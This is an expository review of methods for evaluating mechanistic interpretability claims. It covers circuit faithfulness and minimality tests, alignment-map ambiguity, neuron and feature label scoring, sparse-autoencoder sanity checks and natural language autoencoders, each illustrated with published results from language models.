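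Méloux and colleagues then repeated the analysis on many networks that computed various logic gates. As the width of the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect assignments rose from 8 to 3,700. These figures exclude networks for which they found no explanation. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal assignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit counts are underestimates because they considered only circuits that left out at least 30% of the network.

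Training one network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, which fell as the number of gates rose from one to four and did not change significantly after that. A plausible reason is that a network trained on more tasks has less spare capacity to support alternative explanations. This offers some hope for large language models, which learn a great many tasks, though they are also much wider. The last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 valid circuits, so the problem is not confined to logic gates.

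The totals somewhat exaggerate the disagreement, because the study counts two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. A network can compute the same thing twice, in which case both explanations may be true but incomplete. The study's finding that two different algorithms fit perfectly is more troubling, because at most one of them can describe what a given set of neurons does.

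### Whether uniqueness matters

Méloux and colleagues consider the pragmatic reply that an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Preferring the simplest explanation would not help much, because simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments.

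The reply is convincing as long as the explanations make the same predictions about everything the user cares about. Two explanations with perfect IIA both predict the results of their own swaps, but they can make different predictions about what happens if someone removes a neuron or trains the network further. A user who plans to do either needs an explanation that doesn't fit merely by coincidence.

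Geiger, Harding and Icard take a similar view in their reply to the theorem about unrestricted maps. They compare the theorem with arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical system implements almost any computation. They accept that a network implements an algorithm if any alignment map exists, since the map gives an experimenter full control over the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every implementation explains much. People normally want to know what a system will do in situations they have not yet observed, and a contrived map does not help them predict that.

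In one thought experiment, a child can judge pairs of shapes and pairs of faces. If the child really compares each pair and then compares the results, the same ability should extend to pairs of arrows. If it does not, the hypothesis was wrong or too general. The equivalent for a network is to learn an alignment map on one kind of input and test it on another. Huang and colleagues (2025) used variables located with linear maps to predict whether models would handle unfamiliar versions of a task, such as prices in Turkish lira.

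This test would have exposed the maps that failed on new names. Ordinary held-out data would not have been enough, because the maps did well on unseen sentences with familiar names. But generalisation does not rule out every false connection. In the example of "is" and "are", the gender and number directions would probably both work for nouns not used in the search, so the false connection between them would generalise too.

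### Invented steps

Tests that compare only final outputs can accept hypotheses that include steps the network doesn't perform, as well as ones that leave too much open. Suppose someone adds a step to the equality algorithm that checks whether x₁ equals x₃ but never uses the result, and matches it to a neuron that has no effect on the network's output. Swapping either one leaves the output unchanged, so the algorithm and the network always agree, and the hypothesis keeps its perfect IIA despite the extra step.

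If a network gives the same output for every input, it will match any algorithm that discards its intermediate results and returns that output, however elaborate the algorithm's earlier steps are. An IIA of 100% therefore does not establish causal abstraction in the full sense, which requires the intermediate values to agree as well as the outputs.

Comparing the intermediate values would catch a step that the experimenter has matched to an arbitrary neuron, because that neuron would not reveal the result of the check. But if some neurons happen to reveal whether x₁ equals x₃, the comparison can succeed even though the network never uses the information. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore treat use as a separate requirement. In their account, part of a system represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information in the task, and the part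 could in principle misrepresent the property.

Researchers can apply the requirement that a step be used by reporting interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) separately for swaps that change the algorithm's predicted answer. An invented step has no such swaps, so its perfect score comes entirely from cases where the predicted answer stays the same.

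## Circuits that say where but not how

Most of the hypotheses so far have described steps, such as comparing two objects or adding two numbers. Many researchers instead look for a circuit, the subset of a network's components and connections that produces a behaviour. They hypothesise that these parts are enough, so the behaviour should persist if everything else receives uninformative activations. This hypothesis specifies where the computation happens but not what any part computes.

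### Why faithfulness is not enough

Researchers usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness, which in this literature means how closely its performance matches the whole model's. If the circuit is the whole network, the two performances are identical, so the ratio f that Mueller and colleagues use is exactly 1. This is true of every network and task, so researchers can get a perfect score without learning anything. The whole network is the circuit version of the pass-through hypothesis, since no components are left outside the circuit to replace.

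The usual remedy is to prefer small circuits, which are more specific because they leave more of the network open to replacement.

### Three criteria and one circuit

Wang and colleagues introduced three criteria for circuits together with their account of indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. They proposed that the model finds all the names, discards any name that occurs twice and outputs the one that remains. In the sentence about Mary and John, Duplicate Token Heads detect that "John" has occurred before. S-Inhibition Heads (S stands for the subject, John) then stop the Name Mover Heads from attending to "John", so the Name Mover Heads copy "Mary". Four other classes of heads support or counteract these three.

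Let F(C) be the average logit difference when only the circuit C runs normally. Every attention head outside C is fixed at its average activation on sentences with three unrelated names, which preserves the grammar but removes information about which name is repeated. M is the whole model, and ∖ means "without".

- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- **Completeness:** |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every subset K of the circuit.
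- **Minimality:** for every component v in the circuit, there should be a set K of other components in it for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

Completeness requires the circuit and the model to behave similarly when the same parts are removed from both. Suppose a model contains two copies of a mechanism and needs only one. A circuit with one copy is faithful, but removing that copy from both breaks the circuit and not the model. Wang and colleagues had encountered a similar problem when they removed all the Name Mover Heads at once. The logit difference fell by only 5% because backup heads took over.

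The 26 heads in their circuit have about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Tests on random subsets and whole classes of heads found only small differences between the circuit and the model. A search for the worst subsets found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference. The circuit is therefore incomplete, but these subsets mixed heads from several classes and did not show what was missing.

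When testing for minimality, the experimenter can remove K first, because a component with a backup seems useless until the backup is gone. A circuit containing both copies in the two-copy example therefore counts as minimal. All 26 heads met the criterion, though for some the effect was only about 1% of the model's logit difference.

If the circuit C is the whole network M, both differences are zero, so C is perfectly faithful and complete, and minimality is the only criterion that counts against it.

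None of the criteria tests what the heads do. The formulas contain only sets of heads, so the scores would stay the same if someone swapped the descriptions of the Name Mover Heads and the Duplicate Token Heads. Wang and colleagues needed separate experiments to establish the roles. For example, "discard the repeated name" doesn't specify whether the earlier heads pass on the name itself or its position. Altering the position information in the earlier heads' output had at least 88% of the effect of altering the S-Inhibition Heads directly, while changing the name but not its position had less than 8%, so the earlier heads mainly pass on the position. This account is now so well known that GPT-5 can list the main groups of heads, as a response printed in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) shows.

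### What minimality catches

Testing a circuit for minimality reveals components that it includes but does not need, but not components whose descriptions are too coarse. If someone draws the entire network as one node, the circuit consisting of that node is faithful and complete, and it is also minimal because removing the node destroys the behaviour.

The word also covers requirements of very different strength. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four with a small network that has six nodes:

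v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂

The network combines all six nodes with "exclusive or". Most of the terms cancel, so the output is always x₂. Removing a node means leaving it out of the combination.

| Notion | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
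| Subset-minimal | Removing any set of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

In the second example, v₂ and v₃ cancel each other, so they can be removed only together. A common search procedure goes through the components once and drops each one the circuit works without. Hadad and colleagues prove only quasi-minimality for this procedure. Repeating it until no single component can be removed gives local minimality, but the number of checks can grow with the square of the network's size.

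The last two examples are both subset-minimal but describe different mechanisms. One passes x₂ straight to the output, and the other recovers it by computing x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂). The first is smaller, but this isn't evidence that the network relies on it more, because the network combines all six nodes. Trained networks have the same ambiguity. Méloux and colleagues' small network, for example, had 85 perfect circuits.

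### Testing circuits against chance

A faithfulness gap of 0.46 is hard to judge without something to compare it with. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues therefore turned criteria like these into statistical tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024). Each test rejects its null hypothesis if the data would be too unlikely under it, with a 5% limit on false rejections.

| Test | Null hypothesis | Reference distribution | To pass, the circuit needs the test to |
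|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the model on 40–60% of inputs | Chance, with a tolerance of 10 points | Keep the null |
| Independence | Without the circuit, the model's scores are unrelated to its normal scores | The same scores, paired at random | Keep the null |
| Minimality | Removing an edge has more effect than removing a superfluous edge in over 90% of comparisons | Edges from random paths added to the circuit | Keep the null for every edge |
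| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than a random circuit less than 90% of the time | 100 random circuits of a chosen size | Reject the null |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one at most 90% of the time | Random circuits from the rest of the model, or from all of it | Reject the null |

The minimality test measures how much removing one edge (a connection between components) changes the score on average. Nobody knows in advance which edges are unnecessary, so the researchers created some by adding a random path to the circuit, then removed one of the new edges. They divided the 5% limit by the number of edges tested, because otherwise a large circuit would probably fail by chance.

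They tested six circuits. Two came from Tracr, a tool that translates a program into the weights of a transformer, so the true circuit is known. One reverses a sequence and the other computes the proportion of a given symbol. The other four were published circuits from trained models. One performs induction in a two-layer model, one completes Python documentation in a four-layer model, and two are from GPT-2 small, where one identifies indirect objects and the other completes a year with a later one.

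| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Indirect object identification | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Unclear |

It is unclear whether the Python documentation circuit is minimal, because the main results list it as minimal but the appendix reports that it failed the minimality test and that fewer than half of its edges were significant. In the equivalence test, the circuit for indirect object identification outscored the model on 24% of inputs, and the other three circuits outscored it on 3–10%. Shi and colleagues could also remove about half the edges of the later-year circuit, and about a fifth of those in the indirect object identification circuit, without making either less faithful.

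The circuits did much better when compared with random circuits. Both GPT-2 circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, and the other two were more faithful than random circuits containing 30%. A large random circuit can still miss an essential connection, so these results are good evidence that the published circuits contain the right parts.

Removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing random circuits from the rest of the model. When the random circuits came from the whole model, removing the Python documentation circuit no longer did clearly more damage than removing a random one. Removing either GPT-2 circuit did more damage than removing the entire model, but only when the removed activations were replaced with those from a similar sentence rather than with zeros. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage from removal is not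 enough to judge a circuit.

A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when they detect no problem, so the tests are easier to pass with less data. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss a real difference. The induction dataset had only 40 sequences of text, so the induction circuit may have passed the independence test partly because the test was weak.

### What has changed since

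No single set of tests has replaced Shi and colleagues' tests, but newer work improves on parts of them. Researchers often try many circuits and refine the promising ones, which can make an ordinary significance test misleading. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) offers measures of uncertainty that remain valid no matter when the researcher stops testing, and presents them as a complement to Shi and colleagues' tests.

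*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes that the reference distribution come from random networks, which Sutter and colleagues used as a control for alignment maps. The researcher runs the same interpretability method on the original network and many randomised versions of it, then checks whether the explanation of the original fits better than the explanations of the randomised versions. This is a harder test than comparison with random circuits, because the method also searches each random network for an explanation that fits.

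Comparisons with random circuits can also mislead if the random circuits differ in size from the discovered ones. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), random circuits with more than 1,000 edges touched all 156 components, so they always led to the same conclusion. This made conclusions from discovered circuits seem less stable than conclusions from random ones. With size held fixed, the discovered circuits were more stable. Two defensible analyses disagreed about which band of layers mattered most 27% of the time for discovered circuits and 38% of the time for random ones. The 27% disagreement still shows that circuits can be unreliable even about where a computation happens.

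*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) finds no consensus in the field on how to assess whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or generalizable. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose another framework for evaluating such claims.

### The choice of unit

A circuit is minimal only relative to the units the researcher could remove. Wang and colleagues left all the MLP layers intact when they tested their circuit, although they had found that the model cannot do the task without the MLP layers after the first. Their circuit's 26 heads are 18% of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small. But they counted each head at each position in the sentence as a separate unit, and by that count the circuit is 1.1% of the total.

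*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) shows that a circuit can leave out many attention heads and still include neurons it doesn't need. An earlier edge-removal method found a circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 that left out 43% of the attention heads, but the method treated each MLP layer as indivisible and kept every neuron in all of them. The paper's multi-level search removed 76% of the heads, half of the MLP layers, and 74% and 60% of the neurons in the two parts of an MLP layer.

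Both circuits chose the right name about 95% of the time, but the KL divergence from the model's output was 0.47 for the smaller circuit and 0.17 for the larger one. Some of the extra neurons were therefore unnecessary for choosing the right name but helped reproduce the model's probabilities. They are superfluous only if the circuit is meant to explain just the choice of name.

Edges are a finer unit than components. Mueller and colleagues compare the two by counting a component as all of its outgoing edges. They use circuit-model distance (CMD), the average gap between f and 1. For indirect object identification in GPT-2, one method had a CMD of 0.27 when it selected components and 0.03 when it selected edges. Selecting a component brings in many edges that the task does not need.

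The size of a circuit can depend on where in an MLP layer one measures the neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. Circuits made from the layer's internal activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made from its outputs. This is probably because the layer applies a non-linear function to each internal activation separately, which makes single neurons natural units, and then mixes these activations to produce its output. With a better method for ranking neurons, about 200 were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. But Arora and colleagues tested completeness only by removing the whole circuit, which is less demanding than testing every subset.

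Other researchers build circuits from learned features, which a separate model extracts from the activations. These features can be easier to interpret than neurons, but they only approximate the original activations and often duplicate one another. In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026), removing a single feature usually had no effect. On average, only about 185 features in Gemma-2 2B and about 255 in Llama 3.2 1B had any effect when removed alone. A minimality test that removed one feature at a time would therefore classify most features as unnecessary, including some that matter as a group.

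### How small faithful circuits are

Bayat Makou and colleagues report the size and KL divergence of circuits that perform their copying task in five Pythia models. The number of edges kept follows from the other figures.

| Model | Edges in the model | Share kept | Edges kept | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 1,324 | 32.9% | about 440 | 0.24 |
| 160M | 11,467 | 12.2% | about 1,400 | 0.28 |
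| 410M | 80,581 | 4.3% | about 3,500 | 0.29 |
| 1B | 10,009 | 9.4% | about 940 | 0.48 |
| 1.4B | 80,581 | 2.6% | about 2,100 | 0.50 |

The largest model's circuit contains the smallest share of its model's edges, but it still has nearly five times as many edges as the smallest model's circuit. Someone trying to understand a circuit has to work through all of its edges, however small a share of the model they are. The circuit's size also depends on how much error the researchers tolerate. Moving to the next stricter or looser threshold changed the size by a factor of two to three.

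Many of the edges are also arbitrary. The researchers extracted separate circuits for common and rare tokens. These circuits differed, but the edges that most of them shared were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Edges outside this shared set also helped with tokens of frequencies other than the one they were extracted for, so the differences were not evidence of separate mechanisms.

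Benchmarks summarise the trade-off across many circuit sizes. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a competition based on Mueller and colleagues' benchmark. The best CMD for indirect object identification was between 0.01 and 0.03 in all four models, while random circuits scored about 0.7. On difficult school science questions, the best CMD was 0.18.

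A method can have a low CMD and still find poor small circuits. CMD weights all circuit sizes equally, from 0 to 100% of the edges, so circuits with less than 1% of the edges determine only about 1% of the score. A method could recover nothing at those sizes and everything at larger ones, and still score about 0.01. For anyone who wants a circuit small enough to read, f at that size is a more useful measure. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that CMD also penalises methods for correctly finding components that reduce performance, because including them early lowers f until the circuit also contains the components they counteract.

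Training can make circuits much smaller. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code while forcing nearly all of their weights to be zero. Across 20 simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss. Removing weights after training may not have this effect. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that pruning a trained vision model separated its weights into clearer groups but did not make the circuits for its image classes smaller.

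### A minimal circuit with two readings

One circuit that Gao and colleagues found has seven nodes and four edges. It predicts whether a Python list ends with one closing bracket or two, which depends on whether the list is nested. One node detects opening brackets, an attention head combines its signals from the whole text into a measure of depth, and a second head predicts two closing brackets if the depth is high enough.

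This list of parts doesn't specify how the first head combines the signals. The head could count the opening brackets or average them over all the tokens so far. Both methods give the same answers on lists of similar length, and the circuit has the same nodes and edges either way. Making the circuit smaller could not show which method is used, because the ambiguity is within a head that the task requires.

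The researchers settled the question by examining the head's attention. The head attends about equally to every token, so it computes an average. In a long list, the other tokens should therefore dilute the signal until the model stops recognising that the list is nested, which would not be expected if the head were counting. The full model did fail in this way, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. An unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment also misled the model, but either mechanism could produce that error, so only the long-list test distinguishes them.

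## Descriptions of neurons and features that are too broad

The bracket circuit is easy to follow partly because its nodes have labels, such as "detects opening brackets". Researchers write labels like this for thousands of neurons and features, usually without placing them in a circuit. Each label is a hypothesis about which inputs activate a neuron or feature. A label is too broad if it also fits many inputs that don't activate the neuron or feature. For example, "text about animals" is too broad for a feature that is active only on the names of dog breeds.

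### Precision and recall

To label a neuron, researchers usually collect the inputs that activate it most strongly, and a person or a language model writes down what these inputs have in common. A common way to score the label is to show raters some strongly activating inputs and ask whether the label fits them. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, show that this procedure measures only recall. If A is the set of inputs on which the neuron is active and C is the set that the label fits, then

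recall = |A ∩ C| / |A|

precision = |A ∩ C| / |C|

intersection over union (IoU) = |A ∩ C| / |A ∪ C|

A label's recall is the share of activating inputs that it fits, and its precision is the share of the inputs it fits that activate the neuron. Raters who see only activating inputs cannot notice when a label also fits inputs that don't activate the neuron. The label "something" would have a recall of 1 for every neuron, so it would always pass a test that measures only recall, just as the pass-through hypothesis always passes causal scrubbing.

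Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A "pets" neuron is active only on the dogs and the cat.

| Label | Images it fits | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The label "animal" has the same recall as the correct label, "pet", and "dog" and "cat" each have the same precision as "pet". IoU counts both kinds of error, so only "pet" gets a perfect score.

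### Testing the measures

Oikarinen and colleagues collected 18 measures of label quality and tested each one by damaging correct labels. Suppose the correct label fits k of n inputs, and let cᵢ be 1 if it fits input i and 0 otherwise.

- **Missing Labels Test:** each cᵢ that is 1 becomes 0 with probability ½. The damaged label is too narrow.
- **Extra Labels Test:** each cᵢ that is 0 becomes 1 with probability k/(n − k). This doubles the number of fitting inputs on average, so the damaged label is too broad.

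For the pets neuron, k is 3 and n is 6, so the probability in the Extra Labels Test is 3/3 = 1. All six images get the label, which turns "pet" into "animal".

A good measure should give the damaged label a lower score. If s is the score, a the neuron's activations and c± the damaged label, the change is

Δs = E[s(a, c±) − s(a, c)]

The researchers put all scores on a scale from 0 to 1. A measure passed if Δs was below −0.001 for more than 90% of neurons in both tests, for real neurons from vision and language models as well as for simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. The table gives the results on real neurons for the five measures that passed and six that failed.

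| Measure | Detects missing labels | Detects extra labels | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | Pass |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | Pass |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | Pass |
| F1-score | 94% | 100% | Pass |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | Pass |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | Fail |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | Fail |
| AUC | 95% | 59% | Fail |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 88% | 60% | Fail |
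| Precision | 46% | 100% | Fail |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | Fail |

The F1-score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and AUPRC summarises both over many thresholds. AUC measures how well a score ranks positive cases above negative ones. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on active inputs and the accuracy on silent ones.

In "top-and-random" sampling, half of the test inputs are among those that activate the neuron most strongly, and half are random. Researchers at OpenAI used this sampling in 2023 when they automated the labelling of neurons. Correlation passes both tests with ordinary sampling, but oversampling the strongest inputs makes it behave more like recall. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that scores fell significantly when the test used only random text fragments, though the features it studied still scored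 higher than the alternatives.

Real labels that are too broad don't add images at random. For example, "animal" adds bears and monkeys to "pet", not arbitrary images. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the Extra Labels Test with real broader categories, and got essentially the same results. They also tested how well each measure ranked correct labels above incorrect ones for neurons whose function they knew. Correlation did best, scoring 0.88 out of a perfect 1, while recall scored 0.67. Precision scored 0.80, almost the same as IoU's 0.81, so a measure that fails one of the tests can still be useful for choosing among ordinary candidates.

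### Why rare concepts hide broad labels

Suppose a neuron is active on one input in 10,000 and has a perfect label. The Extra Labels Test extends the label to one more input per 10,000, so the neuron is inactive on half of the inputs that the label now fits. IoU falls from 1 to 0.5. But accuracy falls only from 100% to 99.99%, and balanced accuracy to 99.995%, because the label is still right about nearly all the inputs on which the neuron is inactive. Both changes are far below the threshold of 0.001. In simulations with neurons active on more than 10% of inputs, every measure except recall passed the Extra Labels Test.

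Many of the features that researchers label most often come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to express each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Because each sum uses only a few directions, most features are inactive on most inputs.

Current scoring practice makes this problem worse because it can give broad descriptions high scores. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a language model describes the contexts that activate a neuron most strongly, then uses that description to classify 20 new examples, ten where the neuron is active and ten where it is silent. The score is the share it classifies correctly, which is roughly balanced accuracy. Suppose a neuron is active on one text in 1,000, and a broad description fits that text and nine others. The description's precision is 10%. But fewer than 1% of silent texts fit it, so if the silent examples are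 ordinary texts, the expected score is about 99.5%.

Such scores can still show that one group of neurons is easier to label than another. The sparse model's neurons scored 0.87 on average, compared with 0.61 for those of an ordinary model with the same loss and 0.5 for guessing. But a score of 0.87 does not mean that a neuron would activate on 87% of the texts that fit its label.

### Silent examples that nearly fit

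One remedy is to choose silent examples that resemble the active ones. For the feature that is active on dog breeds, these could be texts about cats, horses and wolves. The label "text about animals" fits these as well as the active examples, so its score on ten of each falls to 50%, while "names of dog breeds" still scores 100%. Random silent examples have the same weakness as a weak set of replacements in causal scrubbing, because hardly any of them could show that the label is wrong.

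The choice of near misses determines what the test can find. Texts about cats would not reveal that the feature responds only to large dog breeds. The test also doesn't measure how often false alarms occur in ordinary text, because the tester has deliberately made near misses more common than they are there. And near misses only test whether a label is too broad, so a separate check is needed to detect one that is too narrow, such as a label that fits only half of the active inputs.

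*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to search for such cases. One model proposes four labels for a feature based on the ten texts that activate it most strongly. It then writes a new text to test each label, and the system measures whether the feature is active on that text. Depending on the result, the models accept, reject or revise the label, or try another text.

In one example, Neuronpedia, a public website of feature descriptions, labelled a feature as English contractions ending in "n't". The feature did not activate on "won't" or "don't", so the label was revised to the ending of "can't". Another feature had a label about synchronisation in multithreaded programs, especially locks. Tests confirmed that it activated on code for locks in several programming languages, but it stayed at its baseline on a sentence about turning the lock on a door. This result ruled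 out the broader label "the word lock", which the texts that activate the feature most strongly might not have ruled out on their own.

The revised labels scored higher on two measures. Generative accuracy is how reliably text written from a label activates the feature, and predictive accuracy is how well the label predicts activations on existing text. Across three language models and four layers in each, generative accuracy averaged 0.59 for SAGE and 0.30 for Neuronpedia, while predictive accuracy averaged 0.71 for SAGE and 0.64 for Neuronpedia. Han and colleagues tested only ten features per layer, so the results for single layers are uncertain. The larger gain in generative accuracy is what we would expect if revision mainly made the labels narrower.

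### Writing new text from the label

Generating text that fits a label and checking whether it activates the feature measures the label's precision. This helps catch labels that are too broad, but it favours labels that are too narrow. In the pets neuron example, "dog" would score as well as "pet". Oikarinen and colleagues warn against relying on generated inputs alone, because they cannot be used to find activating inputs that the label misses.

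*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses this check to train a model that writes labels. The model proposes several labels for a feature, and another language model writes texts that fit each one. A label's score is the highest activation that any of its texts produces. The researchers then train the labelling model to prefer high-scoring labels to plausible ones that score lower, and repeat the process once.

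After training, SAEExplainer's labels reached a generative accuracy of 46% and 55% on two layers of Gemma-2 9B, compared with 21% and 28% for Neuronpedia's default labels and at most 40% and 49% for labels written by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The default label for one feature described web development and programming instructions in general. A text about an HTML button fitted that label but did not activate the feature. SAEExplainer's label mentioned the programming language Dart and some of its libraries, and a text written from it activated the feature strongly.

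However, scoring a label by the highest activation weakens the penalty for being too broad. If someone writes five texts about random animals and half of such texts are about pets, the chance that at least one activates the pets neuron is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%, so "animal" would nearly always get the same score as "pet". Averaging the activations over all five texts would reveal the difference. Training on the highest activation can also reward a label that describes only the feature's strongest trigger, so the gains in generative accuracy do not show that the labels cover everything the feature responds to.

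### Scoring features without labels

A low score may mean that the label is bad or that the feature has no simple meaning. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, separate these possibilities by testing the feature without a label. They show a person or a language model four texts that activate the feature and one that does not, and ask which is the intruder. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

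For 56 features from a small language model, people found the intruder 65% of the time, and 78% of the time when the four texts came from the strongest tenth of activations. A language model's scores for the same features had a correlation of 0.85 with the human scores. Another method, which uses less compute and compares numerical summaries of the texts, had a correlation of 0.48 with the human scores.

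In another version of the task, all five texts activated the feature, but the intruder activated it at a different strength. When four texts came from the strongest tenth of activations and one from the weakest tenth, a language model identified the intruder 51% of the time. Texts that activate a feature weakly therefore often look different from those that activate it most strongly, and a label based only on the latter may miss part of what the feature responds to.

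Intruder detection avoids broad labels by making no claim about what the feature represents. If four texts name dog breeds and the fifth is about tax law, someone who thinks "animals" and someone who thinks "dog breeds" will both pick the tax text as the intruder. Paulo and Belrose drew their intruders from texts that activate other features, and such texts will rarely come close to fitting the pattern. The method therefore gives good evidence that a feature has a recognisable pattern, but anyone who then describes the pattern still has to test that label.

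### Label scores on random networks

Feature labels can score highly even when the network's weights are random. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights. A language model labelled 100 features from each autoencoder and used the labels to judge whether highlighted words in new texts activated the features.

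The scores for trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the trained versions scored higher in the smallest models. When the researchers gave trained models a new random vector for each word every time it appeared, the scores were close to chance. The labels thus captured something consistent about the random networks, but nothing that required training.

One explanation, from commenters in the discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, is that a random network still receives a distinct vector for each token, so an autoencoder can find features that are active on just one token. These features are the easiest to label and predict. One commenter noted that the sampled features from random networks in the study's appendix were all of this type. The discussion also quotes a 2023 check in which Anthropic's researchers found many single-token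 features in a one-layer model with random weights, but could not make much sense of the other features.

Heap and colleagues have evidence for the same explanation. They measured how widely each feature's activation spread across different tokens. In trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, as expected if later layers contain more abstract features. In random models the spread was usually smaller and did not grow. The researchers recommend routinely using random networks as a baseline, along with measures of how abstract features are.

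The random networks passed even with precise labels. "Active on the word 'span'" is about as precise as a label can be, and it may be entirely correct. But the score does not support the claim that the network learned the feature or uses it for anything. A label describes only when a feature is active, so it is compatible with any account of what happens afterwards.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and made the autoencoder partly random instead. The dictionary's directions stayed at their random starting values in one version and could move only a limited distance from them in another. In a third, the directions that determine when each feature is active were random. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, and fully trained ones scored 0.90. This control is less strict than a random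 network, because the activations come from a trained model and the rest of the autoencoder can still adapt to them. But it shows that a high interpretability score is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own features.

Autoencoders are trained to reconstruct activations, and they can do this fairly well using the wrong features. In the same study, Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare. Four types of autoencoder each explained 71% of the variance in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the best recovered 43%.

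### Describing a whole activation in free text

A newer method applies the reconstruction test to ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a pair of language models developed at Anthropic. The verbalizer receives a single activation from the model under study and writes a few short passages about it. The reconstructor receives only this text and tries to reproduce the activation. If h is the original activation, ĥ the reconstruction and h̄ the average activation, the score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

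FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

An FVE of 1 means the reconstruction is perfect, and 0 means it is no better than always returning the average. Both models start as copies of the model under study. The researchers first train them on summaries in which another model guesses what a language model would be attending to at that point in a text, which gives an FVE of about 0.3–0.4. They then train both models on reconstruction, which raises the FVE to 0.6–0.8.

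The texts have been useful in practice. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, they suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. In another case, the text for the end of a line of verse suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the text to be about a mouse, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activations. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

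But the texts contain many false claims, such as quotations that never appeared in the input. Claims about the input's theme are true more often than claims about names or details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading the texts for themes and for claims that recur at several positions, and confirming any conclusion by other methods.

### Identifying an activation without explaining it

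Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests the wrong property. A reconstructor can rebuild an activation from a description that identifies it, even if the description doesn't explain what the activation does in the network. In their example, a description claims that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to identify the activation, in which case the second could be true, false or absent without affecting the score.

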